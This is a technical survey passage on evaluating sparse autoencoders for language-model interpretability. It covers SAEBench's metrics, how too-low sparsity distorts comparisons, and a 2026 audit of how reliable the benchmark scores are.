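Researchers who compare SAEs using sparsity–fidelity curves assume that, at equal L0, the SAE with the smaller reconstruction error is better. This assumption fails if L0 is lower than the number of features present, because a dictionary that mixes features can then reconstruct activations more accurately than the correct one.

In an invented example with two features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), six of ten tokens contain both features at strength 1, one contains only A, one contains only B, and two contain neither. Each token contains 1.4 features on average, but the SAE may use only one latent per token.

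| Tokens | Squared error with the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Squared error with mixed directions, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with both features | 1 each | 0.04 each |
| 2 with one feature | 0 each | 0.36 each |
| 2 with neither | 0 each | 0 each |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.096 |

When two features are present together, the correct dictionary has to leave one out entirely. A mixed latent represents most of both, but introduces small errors when either feature appears alone.

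Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated data with 5 features, of which 2 were active on average, and made one feature tend to appear with the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Four latents each absorbed a piece of the feature they tended to appear with. When the correlation was negative, they absorbed a negative piece of that feature.

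In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 features were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so the correct dictionary would look worse on a sparsity–fidelity plot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so better initialisation can't solve the problem.

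SAEs whose L0 started too low, at 2, and rose to 11 during training also ended with many wrong features. Those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the correct ones. Llama Scope lowers $k$ during training, which is at least the safer direction.

Setting L0 too high causes trouble as well. In the experiment with planted features that the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues cites, raising TopK's $K$ from 20 to 50 cut the recovery rate by about three quarters. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, where 1 means the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a similar decline on other artificial data, with the same threshold, and also gives the reconstruction loss:

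| $k$ | Reconstruction loss | Share of well-represented features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

The loss fell by 97% while the dictionary lost nearly all the correct directions. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered all the features and an L1 SAE recovered 77% of them, so the sparsity rule also mattered, but less than the choice of $k$.

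Recovery rates, like other scores, need caution when compared across papers, because the similarity threshold for counting a feature as recovered varies. In another artificial test, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at the cosine of one third of the smallest angle between any two planted features. If the smallest angle is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.94, so a latent with a similarity of 0.92 would fail their test but pass the survey's.

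Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from how much the decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ of an SAE with $m$ latents overlap:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \rvert$$

Mixed latents share components, so their directions should be more similar. On artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs did best at around this same L0 on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept.

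The evidence from real models is weaker than that from artificial data. For Gemma, the minimum was so broad that the method could rule out very low L0 values but not identify the best one. There may also be no single right L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

If an L0 of 200 is roughly right for these models, most of the recommended range of 20 to 200 is too low. The differences between designs in Karvonen and colleagues' results were also largest below 100, where a small reconstruction error is least reliable as a sign of a good dictionary. Matching L0 is still necessary for a fair comparison of reconstruction, but it doesn't show which dictionary has the better directions. Extending the sweep beyond 200 would at least show whether a design's advantage holds at higher L0.

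### Comparing errors across language models

Explained variance isn't directly comparable across language models, even though it has no units, because models distribute their variance differently. An SAE needs to learn much less to get a high score when a few directions dominate than when the variance is spread evenly. The rise in cross-entropy is also hard to compare because it is an average per token, and models split text into tokens differently. Two models with equal rises can therefore have different total increases in loss on the same passage.

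Kim and colleagues instead measure errors in a common space. They run each model on the same texts, take the middle-layer activations at the end of each text, then standardise and whiten them. Each model's adapter and a small network shared by all the models map these activations into a 3,072-dimensional space and back. Training brings activations for the same text close together in that space while preserving enough information to reconstruct the originals.

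They then trained a single TopK SAE in this space, with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, on 400,000 vectors from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. It left 13.2% to 14.5% of the variance unexplained for these four models, and only 10.6% for OLMo, which they had excluded from training. They argue that the figures are comparable because all of them come from the same space.

Similar reconstruction errors can raise cross-entropy by different amounts. OLMo has the lowest unexplained variance of the five models but the largest rise in cross-entropy, 0.398 nats. Part of the reason could be that OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the shared space, and the adapters preserve only 73% of their variance. The SAE's score in the shared space doesn't include that loss. However, the adapters alone raise OLMo's cross-entropy by only 0.043 nats, so most of the rise probably occurs when the adapter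 turns the SAE's errors back into OLMo activations.

The method also works only for models with sufficiently similar activations. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map from each candidate model to Llama could pick out the matching text among 4,096. The map succeeded at least 98.6% of the time for the models they kept, but less than 3% of the time for Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The shared space therefore can't be used to compare SAE errors on those two models with errors on the other five.

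## SAEBench, a shared test suite

Researchers who proposed new SAE designs in 2023 and 2024 mostly supported them by showing better sparsity–fidelity curves. These curves can hide faults in individual latents, so Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test for them directly. It has eight metrics because they argue that no single metric is good enough. They released a beta version in December 2024 and presented the finished suite at ICML in 2025.

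| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well does the language model predict text from reconstructions? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active? |
| Sparse probing | Can one latent, or a few, detect a labelled concept? |
| Feature absorption | Does a general latent miss cases that a more specific one covers? |
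| RAVEL | Can an edit change one fact about a thing and leave the others alone? |
| Unlearning | Can an edit remove dangerous knowledge and leave other knowledge alone? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can deleting a few latents remove a bias from a classifier? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting one concept's latents spare related concepts? |

Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs to evaluate with these tests. They combined seven designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka with BatchTopK) with three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents). The activations come from the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The target L0 values range from 20 to 640, and the results cover values up to about 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text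 collection, in the same order and with the same library, dictionary_learning.

The tests take about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card for an SAE with 16,000 latents. They first need two and a half hours of preparation, whose results can be reused for later SAEs. In a comment on the beta release, Karvonen put the cost of training six such SAEs, on 200 million tokens each, at about one dollar.

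### Sparse probing

For the concept "this text is in French", the program collects 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, some in French and some not, and cuts each to 128 tokens. It encodes every token and averages each latent's value over each text. It then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between French texts and the rest, and trains a linear classifier, or probe, on those $k$ averages alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on the test texts.

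Karvonen and colleagues repeat this for 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. They use $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on $k = 1$, because one latent per concept would be easiest for a person to work with. Probes on all their SAEs score higher than the same kind of probe on single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 65% on Gemma-2-2B.

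SAEBench has since added a second version of the test, sae-probes, which has 113 tasks and fits the probe more carefully. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both versions on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. With $k = 1$, the SAE scored 72.2% on the original and 76.3% on sae-probes. With $k = 5$, it scored 85.2% on the original. "Sparse probing accuracy" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states both the version and $k$.

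### Why sparsity rewards feature absorption

A latent for the word "short" can absorb "starts with S", so the general "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on that word. The "Lily" latent absorbed part of a latent for female names in the same way. A small calculation shows how much sparsity the SAE gains.

Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ the direction for whatever is specific to "short". They are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activation on "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$.

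| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the two latents | $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ | $\mathbf{s}$ and $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers both an L0 and an L1 penalty, and it lets a TopK SAE use one of its active latents for something else. The encoder can easily produce it. If the general latent has encoder weights $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}$, its pre-activation is 1 on an S word without the $\mathbf{w}$ component and 0 on "short".

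The resulting latent seems to represent "starts with S" but might be active on only 95% of S words, with no obvious pattern to the 5% it misses. The same incentive exists whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

### Measuring absorption

The absorption test uses first letters because the right answer is known for every token. For each letter, the program trains a probe on the residual stream and uses the probe's direction $\mathbf{p}$ as a proxy for the model's feature. Sparse probing then finds the main latent for that letter. If adding another latent raises the sparse probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, that latent also counts as a main latent. Several main latents for one letter are a sign of feature splitting, in which a general concept splits into narrower ones.

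On each test token that the probe classifies correctly, the program measures how much every active latent adds along $\mathbf{p}$. Where the main latents account for less than the whole amount in the activation, the score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}.$$

Suppose the activation on "short" measures 10 along $\mathbf{p}$, with the main latent contributing 2 and other latents contributing 6. The score for this token is 6/(2 + 6), or 75%. If the main latent contributed all 10, the score would be 0. The final score is the average over tokens.

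The rule for which other latents count changed between the December 2024 version and the 2025 paper, so scores from the two are not comparable. In the earlier version, a latent had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with $\mathbf{p}$ and account for at least 40% of the amount in the activation. The 2025 paper sets these thresholds to −1 and 0, so every latent with a positive contribution counts. This catches cases where several latents share the absorption, but it also counts latents that overlap with $\mathbf{p}$ by chance.

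Papers also differ in whether a higher absorption number is better. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the score, so higher is better, while *Feature Hedging* (2025), a study of a related fault in narrow SAEs, reports the score itself, so lower is better. *Feature Hedging* also lists a separate "absorption fraction" in SAEBench's output, for general latents that are weakened rather than inactive.

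### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL tests whether an edit to the latents can make the language model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The program encodes the token "Paris" in a prompt about its country and the token "Tokyo" in another prompt. It replaces some of Paris's latent values with Tokyo's, decodes the result, and puts it back into the residual stream. A mask trained on 7,000 labelled examples determines which values to replace.

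The cause score measures how often the model now gives Japan as the country, and the isolation score measures how often it still gives French as the language. The final score is their average. For the same Gemma Scope SAE as above, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, for a final score of 0.706. Karvonen and colleagues drop the reconstruction error from the edited activation because keeping it often lowered the final score by about 0.02. A RAVEL score therefore also depends on how well the SAE reconstructs "Paris".

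In the unlearning test, a program tries to make the model fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. It looks for latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles. It takes the top 10 or 20 and, whenever one is active, sets its value to −25, −50, −100 or −200. Combined with two limits on how often a latent may be active on Wikipedia, these choices give 16 settings. The program discards any setting that lowers accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, below 99%, then takes the remaining setting with the lowest accuracy on the biology questions.

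The effect of these fixed values, like that of steering strengths, depends on activation scale and decoder length. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent set to −200 with a decoder vector of length one contributes a vector longer than a typical activation.

### SCR and TPP

In the RAVEL and unlearning tests, large changes to a few latents can succeed even if the concept is spread over many others. SCR and TPP instead set latents to zero, which removes a concept completely only if the chosen latents contain all of it.

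In one SCR task, the program trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The program finds the latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, sets the top $N$ to zero, and tests the professor–nurse classifier on a balanced set of men and women in both jobs. The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

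where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If zeroing 20 latents raises accuracy from 65% to 77%, and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 12/30, or 0.40.

TPP needs no biased data. The program trains a probe for each of several professions, including dentist and attorney, then zeroes the latents that matter most to the dentist probe. If that probe's accuracy falls by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy falls by 5 on average, the score for "dentist" is 0.25. The program averages these scores over professions. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper subtracts accuracy before zeroing from accuracy after it, which would make the dentist score −0.25. But published scores are positive, and Chanin describes the metric as a difference between two drops in accuracy.

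Karvonen and colleagues mostly report SCR and TPP with $N = 20$, a number of latents that a person could check by hand. Other papers may choose differently, and it matters a great deal. Chanin's scores for the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE show how much:

| Latents set to zero | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.263 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.345 |

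### Which designs did best

Among the SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics at L0 values between 40 and 200: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. However, the authors' project page describes it as only "near best" on sparse probing. Its lead was largest on absorption and SCR, at 30% to 40%.

The Matryoshka paper gives exact figures for the comparison with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40, using the same suite of baselines. Bussmann and colleagues report:

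| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

ReLU did worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but had the best sparse probing score, at L0 above 200. The other designs scored similarly on most tests. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another variant of TopK, also found similar scores at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. JumpReLU scored 0.22 on SCR, 0.30 on TPP and 0.71 on RAVEL, and TopK scored 0.20, 0.29 and 0.70. A paper could therefore report a clear gain in reconstruction from one of these designs but no visible gain on the tasks.

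Matryoshka's worse reconstruction and lower absorption probably have the same cause. An SAE that absorbs "starts with S" into "short" saves a latent, which it can use to reconstruct something else in the activation. A Matryoshka SAE tends to keep both latents active, so at equal L0 it has fewer latents left to reconstruct the rest of the activation.

Bussmann and colleagues' variations on the design support this explanation. When they gave more weight to the reconstruction from the full dictionary, cross-entropy rose only about as much as with BatchTopK, but absorption and SCR got worse. Using three nested sizes instead of five had a similar effect. With ten, absorption improved slightly and loss recovered fell significantly.

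Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the Matryoshka paper is not an independent check on SAEBench's result. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested the designs on artificial activations with planted features, and Matryoshka recovered the planted directions best despite poor explained variance. This evidence is stronger in one respect, because the planted features are known, but they include parents and children, the structure that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle, so the test may favour them.

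### How width, sparsity and the model change the ranking

Wider dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. Absorption got worse with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. As width increased, SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

The same conflict appears in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs are all JumpReLU. Chanin tested two of them at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, five times each, and reports these averages:

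| | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| SCR, $N = 20$ | 0.363 | 0.263 |

The two SAEs may differ in L0 as well as width, but the pattern fits what Karvonen and colleagues found in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents.

SAEBench suggests that feature splitting may explain why wider SAEs scored worse. If a wide SAE divides "female" among many narrow latents, zeroing 20 of them removes less of the concept. A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary. SAEBench tested this by zeroing up to 500 latents, and most designs still did worse at the larger width. ReLU improved, although it had the lowest scores to begin with.

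Undertraining could also contribute, because SAEs of all widths were trained on the same number of tokens, and under Gao and colleagues' scaling rule the widest need about five times as many as the narrowest. But undertraining can't easily explain the absorption results, because absorption increases with training time.

The best L0 depends on the metric. Automated interpretability scores are better at low L0, while higher values improve loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP and reduce absorption. SCR and sparse probing scores are often best in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They were surprised that TPP and RAVEL scores were best above 400, and that SCR scores were not, since SCR is so similar to TPP.

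Matryoshka often loses its lead above an L0 of 200. Its clearest advantages are therefore at L0 values that may be too low, if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate for Gemma-2-2B is right.

Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappears on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. They may be right, but the evidence for the main finding then comes from only one layer of one model, and other layers can give very different results. On the last layers they tested in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope SAEs scored almost zero on unlearning at every width.

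### What one codebase fixes

A change in training method can reverse how an SAE design compares with others. In SAEBench's beta version, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. For the full release, Karvonen and colleagues switched from Anthropic's 2023 recipe for ReLU SAEs to its 2024 one, and ReLU SAEs then had the most absorption. They believe that a large number of dead latents caused the first result.

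Training every SAE in one codebase removes differences in data, data order, activation scaling and initialisation, but it doesn't guarantee that each design performs as well as it could. All seven designs used a learning rate of 0.0003, which may suit some better than others. The designs with a sparsity penalty can also miss their target L0. Matryoshka training took about 50% longer for the same number of tokens because of its five nested reconstructions.

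These controls also apply only to SAEs inside the suite, so comparing the released SAEs with a new one trained elsewhere brings the differences back. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) handles this better than most. It compares its own SAEs, trained on 28.7 million tokens, with both the final TopK checkpoints from SAEBench and those saved after about 30 million tokens. The earlier checkpoints help because many scores reach most of their final level within 50 million tokens but keep rising slowly. However, *Shaped SAEs* reports that the final checkpoints were trained on 300 million tokens, while SAEBench's own table of settings lists 500 million.

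### Limits of the tests

The tests with labels cover few concepts. An SAE with 65,000 latents might use a few hundred of them for first letters, professions, product types and languages, and the labels do not cover the rest. Gemma-2-2B also did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so the unlearning score depends on a single subject. Karvonen and colleagues add that all of the scores may miss what researchers learn by studying latents by hand.

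SAEBench also doesn't combine its eight metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that SAEBench collects metrics without first defining what a dictionary is for, so nobody can tell which metrics are necessary or what to do when they conflict. They propose that latents should serve as the basic units of an explanation, and derive five requirements from this, such as one latent per concept and one concept per latent. These requirements give a reason to care about absorption, which breaks the match between latents and concepts, but they don't determine how much reconstruction quality one should give up to avoid it.

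Simpler or more direct methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. On RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns directions for attributes such as country and language from labelled examples, instead of choosing among an SAE's latents. It scored 0.87, compared with about 0.70 for the Gemma Scope SAEs, though it also had more parameters and trained for ten passes over the data rather than two. They kept such tasks in the suite to cover a wider range of properties. Scores on these tasks can show that one SAE is better than another, but someone who only wanted to make the model place Paris in Japan would do better without an SAE.

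## How reliable the SAEBench scores are

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench metrics: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and the two versions of sparse probing. He concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that the other scores are noisier than the field assumes. Chanin co-wrote SAEBench and worked on its absorption test, which he left out of the audit because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality.

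He used three tests because each can catch a fault that the others miss. Evaluating one SAE several times shows how much a score varies by chance. Following SAEs through training shows whether a metric moves in the right direction and can distinguish between SAEs. But a metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so he also compared scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

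### Repeating the same evaluation

Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic, so two runs with the same seed should give the same score. But the score still depends on the seed, which can, for example, change which latents are tested. Chanin ran each evaluation with five different seeds on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All the variation in scores came from the evaluation, because the SAE stayed the same.

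| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to two SAEs that a researcher has evaluated once each. If a score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Two equally good SAEs would then differ by less than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$ in 95% of comparisons. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, from five runs. The t-distribution allows for that uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

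$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Suppose SAE A scores 0.735 on sparse probing with $k = 1$ and SAE B scores 0.753. The gap of 0.018 is about half the smallest reliable difference for that metric, so it isn't a reason to prefer B. The same gap on sae-probes with $k = 5$ would be more than twice the smallest reliable difference for that metric.

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. For $S$ evaluations per SAE, Chanin gives

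$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S},$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the t-distribution's multiplier for that many runs. He puts the result at roughly 1.6$s$ for three evaluations and 1.0$s$ for five, but his formula actually gives 2.27$s$ and 1.46$s$. This matters for the invented pair. With three evaluations each, a gap of 0.018 would pass the threshold he states (0.014) but not the correct one (0.020). With five evaluations each, the correct threshold is 0.013 and the gap would count.

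The thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the exercise on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE, one for GPT-2 small and one from Llama Scope. His tables show larger differences in standard deviation than the variation of up to about twofold that he reports. For TPP with $N = 20$, the standard deviation was 0.021 on the narrower Gemma Scope SAE and 0.001 on the GPT-2 one. For sparse probing with $k = 1$, the Llama Scope SAE's standard deviation of 0.003 would give a threshold of about 0.012 instead of 0.035. A precise threshold therefore requires measuring the noise on the SAE being evaluated.

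Noise can also differ between parts of one metric. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the final score, which is their average, had a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard deviation of the average would have been about 0.013, so one score must fall by almost as much as the other rises. A difference of 0.01 is therefore reliable for the final score but far too small to be reliable for the cause score alone.

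### Scores during training

Training is also partly random, so a reliable difference between two SAEs doesn't show that one design is better. Chanin therefore trained his own SAEs, all with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first four were a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated it at many points during training.

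Automated interpretability, RAVEL's final score and both versions of sparse probing rose during training. SCR with $N = 10$ fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not for the two Matryoshka SAEs. With $N = 50$ or more, it fell for all four. For all four, TPP rose slightly with $N = 10$ and fell with $N = 50$ or more. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting for both metrics, whereas Karvonen and colleagues mostly report 20. With $N = 20$, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP fell for one SAE and rose for three.

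This seems to contradict *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SCR and TPP and found that both scores rose on average during training. But that training lasted only about 200 million tokens, and SCR gained 85% of its final value in the first 20 million. Chanin measured his slopes after the first 100 million tokens, so both results would hold if the scores rose quickly and then drifted down. Chanin writes that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but he dropped the untrained SAEs from this analysis.

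Falling scores indicate a fault in the metric only if the dictionaries are improving, and they may not be improving in every respect. Absorption increases with training time, and the L0 values of 50 and 100 are well below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate for this model. The falling SCR and TPP scores might therefore reflect a real decline that does not show up in the other metrics.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

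Researchers more often compare small variations on one design. To test this case, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes the program drew at random at each step. He trained each variant with three seeds, for 12 runs of 300 million tokens each. He then split the variation in each score into differences between variants, between seeds and between checkpoints of the same run.

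In simulations of pure noise, differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 20%. Four of these are the share of live latents and three closely related measures of reconstruction. Only the other three, sae-probes with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and RAVEL's final score, measure the quality of the latents.

RAVEL's result is weaker than this count suggests. The simulation treated every checkpoint as independent, but a lucky training run can score well at all its checkpoints. An analysis of variance on Chanin's figures compares variants with training runs instead. If the variants are equally good, it gives RAVEL's result a probability of roughly 10%, and the results for the two sae-probes scores probabilities below 1%. RAVEL's ranking of the variants also varied more between seeds, with an average rank correlation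 of 0.20, against 0.67 for sae-probes at those two settings. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

On each of three metrics (SCR with $N = 10$, TPP with $N = 10$, and sparse probing with $k = 1$), a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. For any one metric, this would happen by chance 38% of the time, so it is weak evidence against that metric. But a researcher who trained each variant once could have reported any of three variants as the best, depending on the seed.

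The metrics also agreed less with each other when the SAEs were similar. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 on the first four SAEs, which differed a lot, and 0.08 on the Matryoshka SAEs. Some disagreement is expected, because Karvonen and colleagues chose metrics that measure different properties. The correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with $k = 1$ and with $k = 10$ is more worrying, although rankings of four SAEs can easily disagree that much by chance. We also don't know whether the four variants differ in quality apart from reconstruction, and if they don't, a metric should not separate them.

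### SynthSAEBench and its two truth scores

To settle whether a metric measures the right thing, one needs a case where the right answer is known. *SynthSAEBench* provides one in the form of a program that generates artificial activations. Its standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in 768 dimensions. The program builds each activation as follows:

1. It picks which features are present. The commonest has a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
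2. It enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A child can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
3. It gives each remaining feature a random strength, which for a child also depends on the parent's strength.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

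An average activation contains 34 features. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because real language models probably have more features than any dictionary has latents. A perfect score therefore doesn't require finding every feature.

The first truth score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures the decoder directions. A program pairs each of the $m$ latents with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages their similarity:

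$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lvert \cos(\mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{g}_{\pi(j)}) \rvert$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $\mathbf{g}_{\pi(j)}$ that of the feature paired with it.

The second score, F1, measures whether latents are active at the right times. Suppose a latent is active on 100 activations, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature occurs in 160 activations altogether. Precision is 80/100 = 0.8, recall is 80/160 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The final score is the average over latents.

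F1 and MCC can be highest for different SAEs. Raising L0 makes latents active more often, which improves recall but lowers precision, so F1 eventually falls. MCC usually levels off or keeps rising slowly, since it doesn't measure when latents are active.

Even Matryoshka, the best design on both MCC and F1, reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time based on what the reconstruction still lacks, explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. These SAEs had apparently learned to use the overlap to improve reconstruction instead of finding the features themselves.

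### Which metrics track the truth

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, five designs at seven L0 levels each. He rebuilt sparse probing, TPP and SCR with planted features in place of concepts such as professions. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so he couldn't test them this way. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC.

| Metric | Settings | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
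|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | $k$ = 1, 4, 16 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | $k$ = 1, 4, 16 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP | $N$ = 10, 100, 500 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | $N$ = 10, 100, 500 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The second row uses tasks such as detecting whether two features are both present, where one is common enough for the SAE to have learned and the other is probably too rare. Sparse probing tracks MCC in both kinds of task, but it becomes too easy at high $k$. With $k = 16$, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

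TPP with $N = 10$ is unrelated to MCC and negatively correlated with F1 (−0.69). TPP tracks MCC better when Chanin applies it to rare features that the SAEs probably have no latents for. This suggests that TPP partly measures how features mix.

SCR's results are more mixed. With $N = 10$, it tracks MCC about as well as sparse probing does with $k = 1$, and the correlation is still positive at $N = 20$. But Chanin built a perfect dictionary from 4,096 of the true directions, gave it the correct latent values, and found that it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with $N = 10$. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent to represent a feature, so deleting ten also removes other information. That would fit the negative correlations at larger $N$, where better dictionaries tend to score worse.

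SCR also depends on the batch size used to train its probes, which papers rarely have reason to mention. In a test that included the perfect dictionary and three damaged ones, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 at the default batch size of 16 and 0.54 at 64. Chanin also reports that the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on three altered versions of the artificial data. But he trained only five SAEs on each version, and with so few, a true correlation of 0.65 could easily produce both figures.

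Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability can't detect a broken decoder, because none of them uses it. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. These three scores hardly changed, so someone who wants to edit a model's activations can't rely on them. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but that drop is within its noise.

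### Why the sae-probes version does better

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable metric in the suite. It uses 113 datasets, while the original sparse probing test, by his count, draws its tasks from 5. Averaging over more datasets reduces the influence of any one of them. If every dataset contributed equal and independent noise, going from 5 to 113 would divide the noise in the average by about 4.8.

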